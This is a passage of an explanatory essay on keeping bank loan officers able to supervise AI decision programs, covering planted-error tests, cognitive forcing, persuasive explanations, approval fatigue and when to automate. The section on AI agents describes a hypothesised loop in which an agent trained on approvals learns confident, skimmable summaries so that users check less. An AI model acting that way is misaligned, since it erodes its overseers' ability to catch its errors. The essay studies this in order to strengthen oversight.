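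If possible, the bank should introduce the program in one team a few months before the other. If both teams' scores fall at the same time, the cause may be a busy season or a change in applicants rather than the program. In the Polish colonoscopy study, a similar rise in workload made it hard to tell whether AI had caused the decline. A bank that already uses a program can still start measuring, but it won't know how far its officers' scores had fallen before then.

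### How often to measure and when to act

No research has established how often to measure. The bank could reasonably start by planting errors continuously and reviewing the catch rate every three months. It could give unaided tests every three months in the first year and every six months after that, and ask officers about ownership twice a year. Officers should rate their ownership before they learn the latest results, since good or bad news could change their answers. The bank should also repeat all three measurements after a major update to the program.

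Small changes may mean nothing. If officers catch a share *p*₁ of *n*₁ planted errors in one period and *p*₂ of *n*₂ in another, the difference has a 95 per cent margin of error of about:

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

With 100 planted errors in each period, a fall from 80 to 70 per cent is within the 12-point margin, so it could easily be chance. A fall to 65 per cent exceeds the margin. If the catch rate falls by 5 points every quarter, each fall will be within the margin, but the total after three quarters will exceed it. The bank should therefore compare each result with the baseline as well as with the previous result.

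Ownership ratings fluctuate too. Bart, Wenke and Rieger (2023), in *A German translation and validation of the sense of agency scale*, found only moderate agreement between the answers people gave on two occasions. If individual officers' ratings typically moved by about a point between surveys, a change of less than half a point in the average for a team of 20 could be due to chance.

The bank should act at once on some results, such as a catch rate clearly below the level it has decided it needs. The most important trend to look for is steady or rising accuracy alongside a falling catch rate or unaided test score, because the usual reports would not show the decline. If this trend appears, the bank should check what has changed in the program, the workload and the files before deciding what to do. A fall in ownership alone is a reason to talk to the officers.

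These rules will produce some false alarms. If a bank makes ten independent comparisons a year for a team and each has a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly showing a decline, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 22 per cent. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation rather than disciplinary action.

Averaging the three measures would hide the trend that matters most. Suppose the car loan team had caught 50 per cent of planted errors a year earlier, scored 70 per cent on the unaided test and rated its ownership at 4.0. To put the rating on the same scale, the bank could calculate:

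ownership out of 100 = (rating − 1) ÷ 6 × 100

The old rating becomes 50 and the new one of 6.4 becomes 90. The average of the three measures is 57, the same as a year ago, although the team now catches less than half as many errors. The officers' growing confidence has offset their declining performance.

### Targets, surveillance and blame

Any of these measures can become misleading once people's pay depends on it. Officers can warn each other about planted files, and managers can send only their best people to the unaided test. Ownership ratings are the easiest to manipulate, because people only have to tick a higher number. It's safer to keep all three measures out of bonuses and rankings, and to judge managers by whether they investigate problems.

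Staff may also see the measurements as surveillance. Planted errors, review times and records of reopened files can together show in detail how an officer spends the day. The bank should tell officers what it records and why, and collect no more than it needs. Test results should go to each officer as feedback and to managers mainly as team figures, although someone must know if an officer can't safely work alone.

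Ownership surveys need stronger privacy protection. An officer who thinks her manager can see her answers is unlikely to admit that she regards the decisions as the computer's. People in the survey by Wei and colleagues were already careful about discussing AI with coworkers. Removing names may not be enough in a team of four, so the bank could combine results from small teams or have an outside organisation run the survey.

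The greatest danger is that a bank uses the figures to punish officers for a workload it set. Before blaming an officer for a low catch rate, the bank should repeat the check with enough time for each file. Suppose she catches 20 per cent of planted errors at 2.4 minutes a file and 80 per cent of similar errors at 10 minutes. She can recognise most of the errors when she has time, so the bank should reduce her quota or stop relying on her review. If she still caught only 20 per cent at 10 minutes, the cause might be poor training, missing information or a badly designed screen, none of which is necessarily her fault.

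## What preserves understanding, and when is it worth the cost?

Giving an officer 10 minutes a file instead of 2.4 would cut her output from 200 files a day to 48, so the bank would need about four times as many officers. Whether that is worth paying for depends on how often the system is wrong.

For 10,000 decisions, the quick review takes 400 hours and the slow one about 1,667. If the slower pace raises the catch rate from 20 to 80 per cent, as in the last example, the extra 1,267 hours catch another 120 of the older system's 200 errors, or one for every 11 hours. The better system makes only 50 errors, so the same extra hours catch another 30, or one for every 42 hours. A bank might still think that preventing a wrongful refusal justifies 42 hours of review, but only if the refusal is a serious one.

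These catch rates are invented. The closest experimental support comes from the simulated flight tasks, in which people efficiently caught faults the software missed when watching the gauges was their only job. Researchers have tested several less demanding remedies more directly.

### Deciding before seeing the score

"Cognitive forcing" means making people think about a case before they can accept a machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an early test of it in *To Trust or to Think*. People chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrate in a meal, and a simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Some people had to choose before they saw the suggestion, some saw it only if they asked, and others had to wait for it.

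People still accepted some wrong suggestions with these designs, but fewer than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others.

A loan officer could record her own decision before the score appears. If this takes 10 minutes a file, doing it for every file would reduce the number she handles by as much as the smaller caseload would. If she did it for a random tenth of files, she would average 3.16 minutes a file and could handle about 152 a day. It is unclear whether this would make her more careful with the rest.

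Another design gives people evidence for and against each option but no recommendation. In an experiment on assessing houses, *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) found that people used the evidence more often with this design than when they got a recommendation, but many followed misleading evidence to a wrong answer. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions, and participants paid limited attention to the evidence. So removing the recommendation doesn't guarantee that people will think the decision through themselves.

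Starting without AI may do more for ownership. Market Business News' *Starting an idea without AI changed employees' sense of ownership* describes an experiment by Moran Lazar and colleagues with 403 H&M employees. The researchers gave the employees half an hour to develop an idea for using shop space more sustainably, and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o throughout, begin with it and finish alone, or begin alone and then use it. Employees who worked alone for part of the time felt more strongly that the idea was theirs, particularly if they began alone.

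The researchers asked about ownership immediately afterwards, and nobody had to catch an error. Inventing an idea also leaves more room for personal expression than applying a lending policy. The result still suggests that the order of work matters for ownership, whereas the postcard experiment suggested that lightly editing a finished text does little to increase it.

### Practice, accountability and advance notice

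Briefly returning to manual work can make people better at supervising automation. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this with the same kind of flight simulation as in the earlier complacency experiments. Some participants monitored the gauges themselves for ten minutes in the middle of a session, then switched back to the software. Afterwards, they detected more of the faults the software missed than participants who had used the software throughout.

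The benefit appeared within one session, so it probably came from renewed attention rather than from rebuilding a lost skill. Regular unaided work at the loan desk might also rebuild skill, but this experiment supports only the effect on attention. It also suggests that an hour of unaided work every week may keep officers more alert than a full day every three months, even though the quarterly day takes less time overall.

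Making people accountable for accuracy has had mixed results. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students do a simulated flying task with an unreliable aid. Those who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed less wrong advice. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have this effect. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) told professional pilots that they would be accountable, it made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway.

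The students' result should worry a bank that holds officers accountable mainly for turnaround. A bonus for accuracy might not solve the problem, because an officer who approves everything unread is still right 99.5 per cent of the time with the better system. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that motivating reviewers may become harder and more expensive as AI becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. The bank can hold officers accountable for finding planted errors, but only if they have enough time and information to do so.

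In *Agency Modulates Interactions with Automation Technologies* (Le Goff et al., 2018), participants who were shown what an automated aircraft system would do next felt more in control and accepted the system more readily. A loan program could similarly show the officer that it will send a refusal at three o'clock because it counts two open credit cards, which would give the officer time to stop the refusal. However, greater acceptance may not be a benefit when the system is wrong.

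| Remedy | Type of test | Effect | Cost at the loan desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller caseload | Flight simulation with one task or several | People with only one task caught more faults | Four times the staff, at 10 minutes a file |
| Deciding first | Experiment on changing ingredients | People accepted fewer wrong suggestions | A quarter fewer files a day, if used for one file in ten |
| Evidence without a recommendation | Two experiments with different results | People used the evidence more in one, with no better decisions in the other | Reading time, and software that can supply both sides |
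| Short periods of manual work | Flight simulation | People caught more faults afterwards | About 2.5 per cent of a 40-hour week, for one hour a week |
| Accountability for accuracy | Simulated flying by students and pilots | Fewer errors among students, no clear effect of telling pilots | Little time, but a risk of unfair blame |
| Notice of the next action | Supervision of a simulated aircraft | People felt more in control and accepted the system more | A change to the software |

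Most of this evidence comes from short simulations, so it tells us more about keeping people attentive than about keeping them knowledgeable. A bank has reason to start by having officers decide before they see the program's output and regularly do some work manually, because both also give them practice in the judgement they would need if the program failed.

### Why an explanation can reduce checking

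A system might help reviewers by explaining its recommendations. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage* with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 real proposals for improving access to health care. They worked without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation on whether each proposal should go through to the next round, or with that recommendation and a written rationale.

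With AI, evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds (facts that evaluators could check), including a rationale made no significant difference. But when the grounds were a matter of judgement, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

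A later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), covers 3,002 decisions. Adding explanations to the recommendations made evaluators more compliant but did not improve their decisions. Evaluators agreed more with rationales that were more persuasive and more consistent across criteria. Lane and colleagues suggest that people take a coherent story as a sign that the answer is right.

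This is risky because a language model produces both its recommendation and its explanation by generating plausible text, so the explanation may not describe what led to the recommendation. An officer who reads that an applicant's income "lacks stability" may feel that somebody has already looked into it, and not check it herself. If she had seen only "refuse", she would have had to open the file to find a reason.

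The study's claims about quality are less certain than its claims about compliance. The 2025 version found that both AI groups did better than evaluators working alone. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that a newer version found an improvement only for recommendations without explanations, and that explanations led people to reject more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. The panel's opinion was the standard for a correct decision, and nobody yet knew which projects would succeed.

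Lending experiments have found similar problems. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot study in which people without lending expertise saw what each option would probably earn or lose. They relied more on the AI's recommendations, especially the wrong ones. A figure for expected profit comes from the same model as the recommendation, so it can contain the same mistake even though it looks like independent evidence.

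Explanations can also lead people to override AI recommendations more often without making their decisions more accurate. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender instead of facts relevant to the task. These overrides were no more accurate than the others. But *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations designed to show whether parole recommendations were fair helped in an experiment with 48 people.

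Some reviewers may prefer not to know why an AI made a prediction. In an experiment by Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, people acted as lenders and could look at an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or borrowers who weren't white, people were more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Bank officers who are paid by loan performance could therefore leave even good explanations unread.

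Explanations are probably most useful when they are easy to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes research in which people's reliance on wrong advice depended on how much mental effort it took to engage with an explanation and how much they gained by doing so. A paragraph about an applicant's financial habits takes longer to verify than a link to the two credit cards that the program counted as open. With the link, the officer could spot an error in seconds, but not one caused by information the program ignored, so the officer would still need to read the rest of the file.

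Banks should still give applicants explanations, because they need reasons to contest a refusal. But a bank shouldn't count an explanation screen as a safeguard until it has tested whether officers catch more planted errors with the screen than without it.

### Stating reasons before an agent acts

The remedies so far assume one decision at a time, but an AI agent may take dozens of steps to finish a job and ask for permission along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents wear down the abilities people need to supervise them. Users must follow a fast stream of plans, tool use and results while doing their own work. After many requests for permission, they stop paying attention to what they approve, which developers call approval fatigue. They also lose practice at the work itself, like Bainbridge's plant operators.

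Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired user approves a plan because its summary sounds confident. If the developer treats approvals as a sign of success when training the next version, the agent may learn to write more confident summaries and plans that are easier to skim. Users would then check even less, and approval would become a poor measure of quality just as developers come to depend on it.

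Their proposals include having users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. At important moments, the software would also show them questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" A bank officer about to let an agent refuse 50 applications might write that she is assuming last night's income data are complete. She would then have a specific fact to check, and if the refusals turned out to be wrong, the bank would know what she had assumed.

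Mitchell and colleagues argue for their proposal without testing it, and nobody else has tested all of it. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment gives some support to making people decide first, and the experiment with novice programmers gives some support to making them explain, at least when combined with feedback and extra time. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence that AI use weakens thinking comes partly from users' own reports and from the small EEG study of essay writers, which can't support much. The feedback loop is a reasonable fear that developers could investigate, but the paper doesn't measure it.

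Requiring reasons could fail in the same way as requiring approval. If an agent asks 60 times a day and each answer takes 30 seconds, the user spends half an hour writing and will soon start pasting the same sentence. Mitchell and colleagues recognise that users tire of such requests. They suggest limiting what an agent may do without permission, grouping related steps for review, and saving attention for decisions that need human judgement. A fair trial would assign some users to give reasons for consequential steps and others only to click "approve". After several months, once the novelty had worn off, it would compare the share of errors each group caught.

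### The case for not understanding

The strongest objection to spending money on reviewers' understanding is that people rely every day on things they don't understand. Passengers can't explain an aircraft's flight controls, and patients rarely know how a medicine works. They are protected by trials, inspections and manufacturers who have to answer for failures. Demanding that a pharmacist understand the chemistry of every tablet would be odd, and demanding that a loan officer understand every score is perhaps equally odd. The objection is stronger because the extra work delays decisions and may not improve them.

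In some tasks, involving people makes the result less accurate. Tech Times' *AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels* (2026) describes a forecasting contest based on 30 new projects on the fundraising site Kickstarter. Language models and 346 experienced managers predicted which of two projects would raise more money, before anyone knew the outcome. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking, while the human evaluators' ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Combining human and AI predictions gave worse results than the AI alone.

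The contest is good evidence against automatically averaging in a human opinion. It is weaker evidence about a reviewer who accepts almost every prediction and steps in only when she finds a factual mistake, such as a project counted twice. Thirty projects on one website are also a narrow test. Still, Dell'Acqua's recruiters also overturned correct advice, so a bank can't assume that its officers won't do the same.

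Outside audits may protect applicants better than a hurried reviewer. Suppose the program miscounts closed credit cards and gets one decision in 200 wrong as a result. Auditors who carefully rework 400 random files have an 86.5 per cent chance of seeing at least one such case (1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰). At half an hour each, that takes 200 hours, half as long as skimming all 10,000 files. Once the auditors recognise the mistake, the bank can correct the program and reopen every affected case, whereas an officer who notices it may fix only the file in front of her. Green's institutional oversight follows the same reasoning and requires evidence before an agency uses an algorithm.

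The objection is convincing about many reviewers, but some people still need to understand the decisions. Auditors have to know lending well enough to recognise a bad refusal, and someone has to be able to repair the program. Lenders' programs and borrowers' circumstances also change, whereas medicines stay the same between trials. And an audit that finishes in March comes too late to help an applicant who loses a house in January. The organisation therefore has to decide who needs to understand what, and it may need only a few people with that understanding.

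### Four questions about the decision

Human understanding matters more when conditions change often, because a system's past performance may not hold under new conditions. A program that sorts post by postcode can run for years with only occasional checks. A credit model may become unreliable within months of a recession starting, before repayment figures show the problem. The bank then needs people who can recognise unusual cases and, if necessary, decide them by hand.

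The bank should also ask whether errors are easy to notice. A customer who receives somebody else's statement will complain, but a qualified applicant who gets a plausible refusal may never discover the mistake. The bank can often learn about visible errors from complaints and corrections. To find hidden ones, it needs audits or reviewers who examine the file.

If the bank can fully reverse the harm from a wrong decision, it can check the decision afterwards. A wrong fee does the customer little harm if the bank refunds it within a week. Restoring a home after a wrongful repossession may be impossible, so someone has to find the mistake before the bank takes the home. Even an error the bank can correct can cause harm it can't undo, for example if a wrong fee makes the customer miss a rent payment.

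Finally, someone may be owed reasons for a decision. A person with access to the file must then be able to explain the decision accurately and change it if the explanation reveals a mistake, but not everyone who handles the case needs to understand it. A small team that handles disputes could explain and correct decisions better than 20 officers who each recognise only the score.

Even when these concerns apply, a reviewer won't necessarily help. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues send each job through a series of gates. In their example, a British loan-approval job is classed as "hybrid", meaning that AI makes the decisions and a human supervises, because its regulatory risk of 0.85 exceeds their limit of 0.70. Their method also gives a warning when automated tasks take up at least 80 per cent of the working time in a process, but cancels it if regulation requires human involvement at some step.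 Neither rule tests whether the human catches errors. A bank should test whether its reviewers catch planted errors before it treats the hybrid arrangement as safe.

### Automate with audit: matching repayments

Suppose a program assigns a million loan repayments a year to customers' accounts and gets 1,000 wrong. The task changes little, customers soon notice a missing payment, and the bank can move the money to the right account. Anyone who asks for an explanation needs only a correct record of where the payment went.

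Reviewing every match for 30 seconds would take about 8,333 hours. If reviewers caught half the errors, that would be nearly 17 hours for each error they caught, and most of those errors would have come to light anyway, so full automation is better here. The bank can check 2,000 random payments every three months. It would expect to find about two errors, so ten would be a clear warning. It should also delay late fees and reports to credit agencies until someone has ruled out a matching error, and keep a few people who can match payments if the system breaks down.

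### Keep a practised reviewer: loan refusals

Refusing a loan is different because economic conditions change, wrong refusals are hard to detect, and applicants may lose a home or a business opportunity. They also need an explanation. But the bank doesn't have to review every decision in the same depth.

If the program refuses 2,000 of 10,000 applicants, officers could spend 10 minutes on each refusal in about 333 hours, less than the 400 hours they now spend skimming all the files. However, officers who received only refusals would know the program's decision before opening the file, and they might forget what a sound application looks like. The bank could mix in 2,000 randomly chosen approvals and hide the score until the officer has recorded her decision and main reason. This would bring the total to about 667 hours and check a quarter of the approvals.

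A second officer would settle disagreements, so that the first doesn't add errors by overturning good decisions. Deciding before they see the score gives officers practice in the skill they need when the program fails, and a reason to regard the decision as their own. The bank would still plant errors to test whether the arrangement works. If the catch rate stayed below what the bank needs even at 10 minutes a file, the bank should either stop presenting the officers as a safeguard and rely on audits and a well-staffed appeals team, or return the decisions to people.

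### Do not automate: repossessing a home

Suppose the same bank decides 60 times a year whether to repossess a borrower's home. The cases involve illness, divorce, disputed payments and promises made by phone, and a family may have moved out before anyone discovers a mistake. Staff spend five hours on each case, or 300 hours a year. A program that halved that time would save 150 hours a year.

The bank would find it very hard to show that the program was good enough. Even if the program agreed with a panel of experts in all 60 cases, at the 95 per cent confidence level its true error rate could be nearly 5 per cent. By the time the bank had collected several years of cases, its lending policy and the program would probably have changed. Staff should therefore decide these cases without a recommendation. Software can still gather the documents and total the missed payments, and a colleague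 can check that total against the account in a few minutes.
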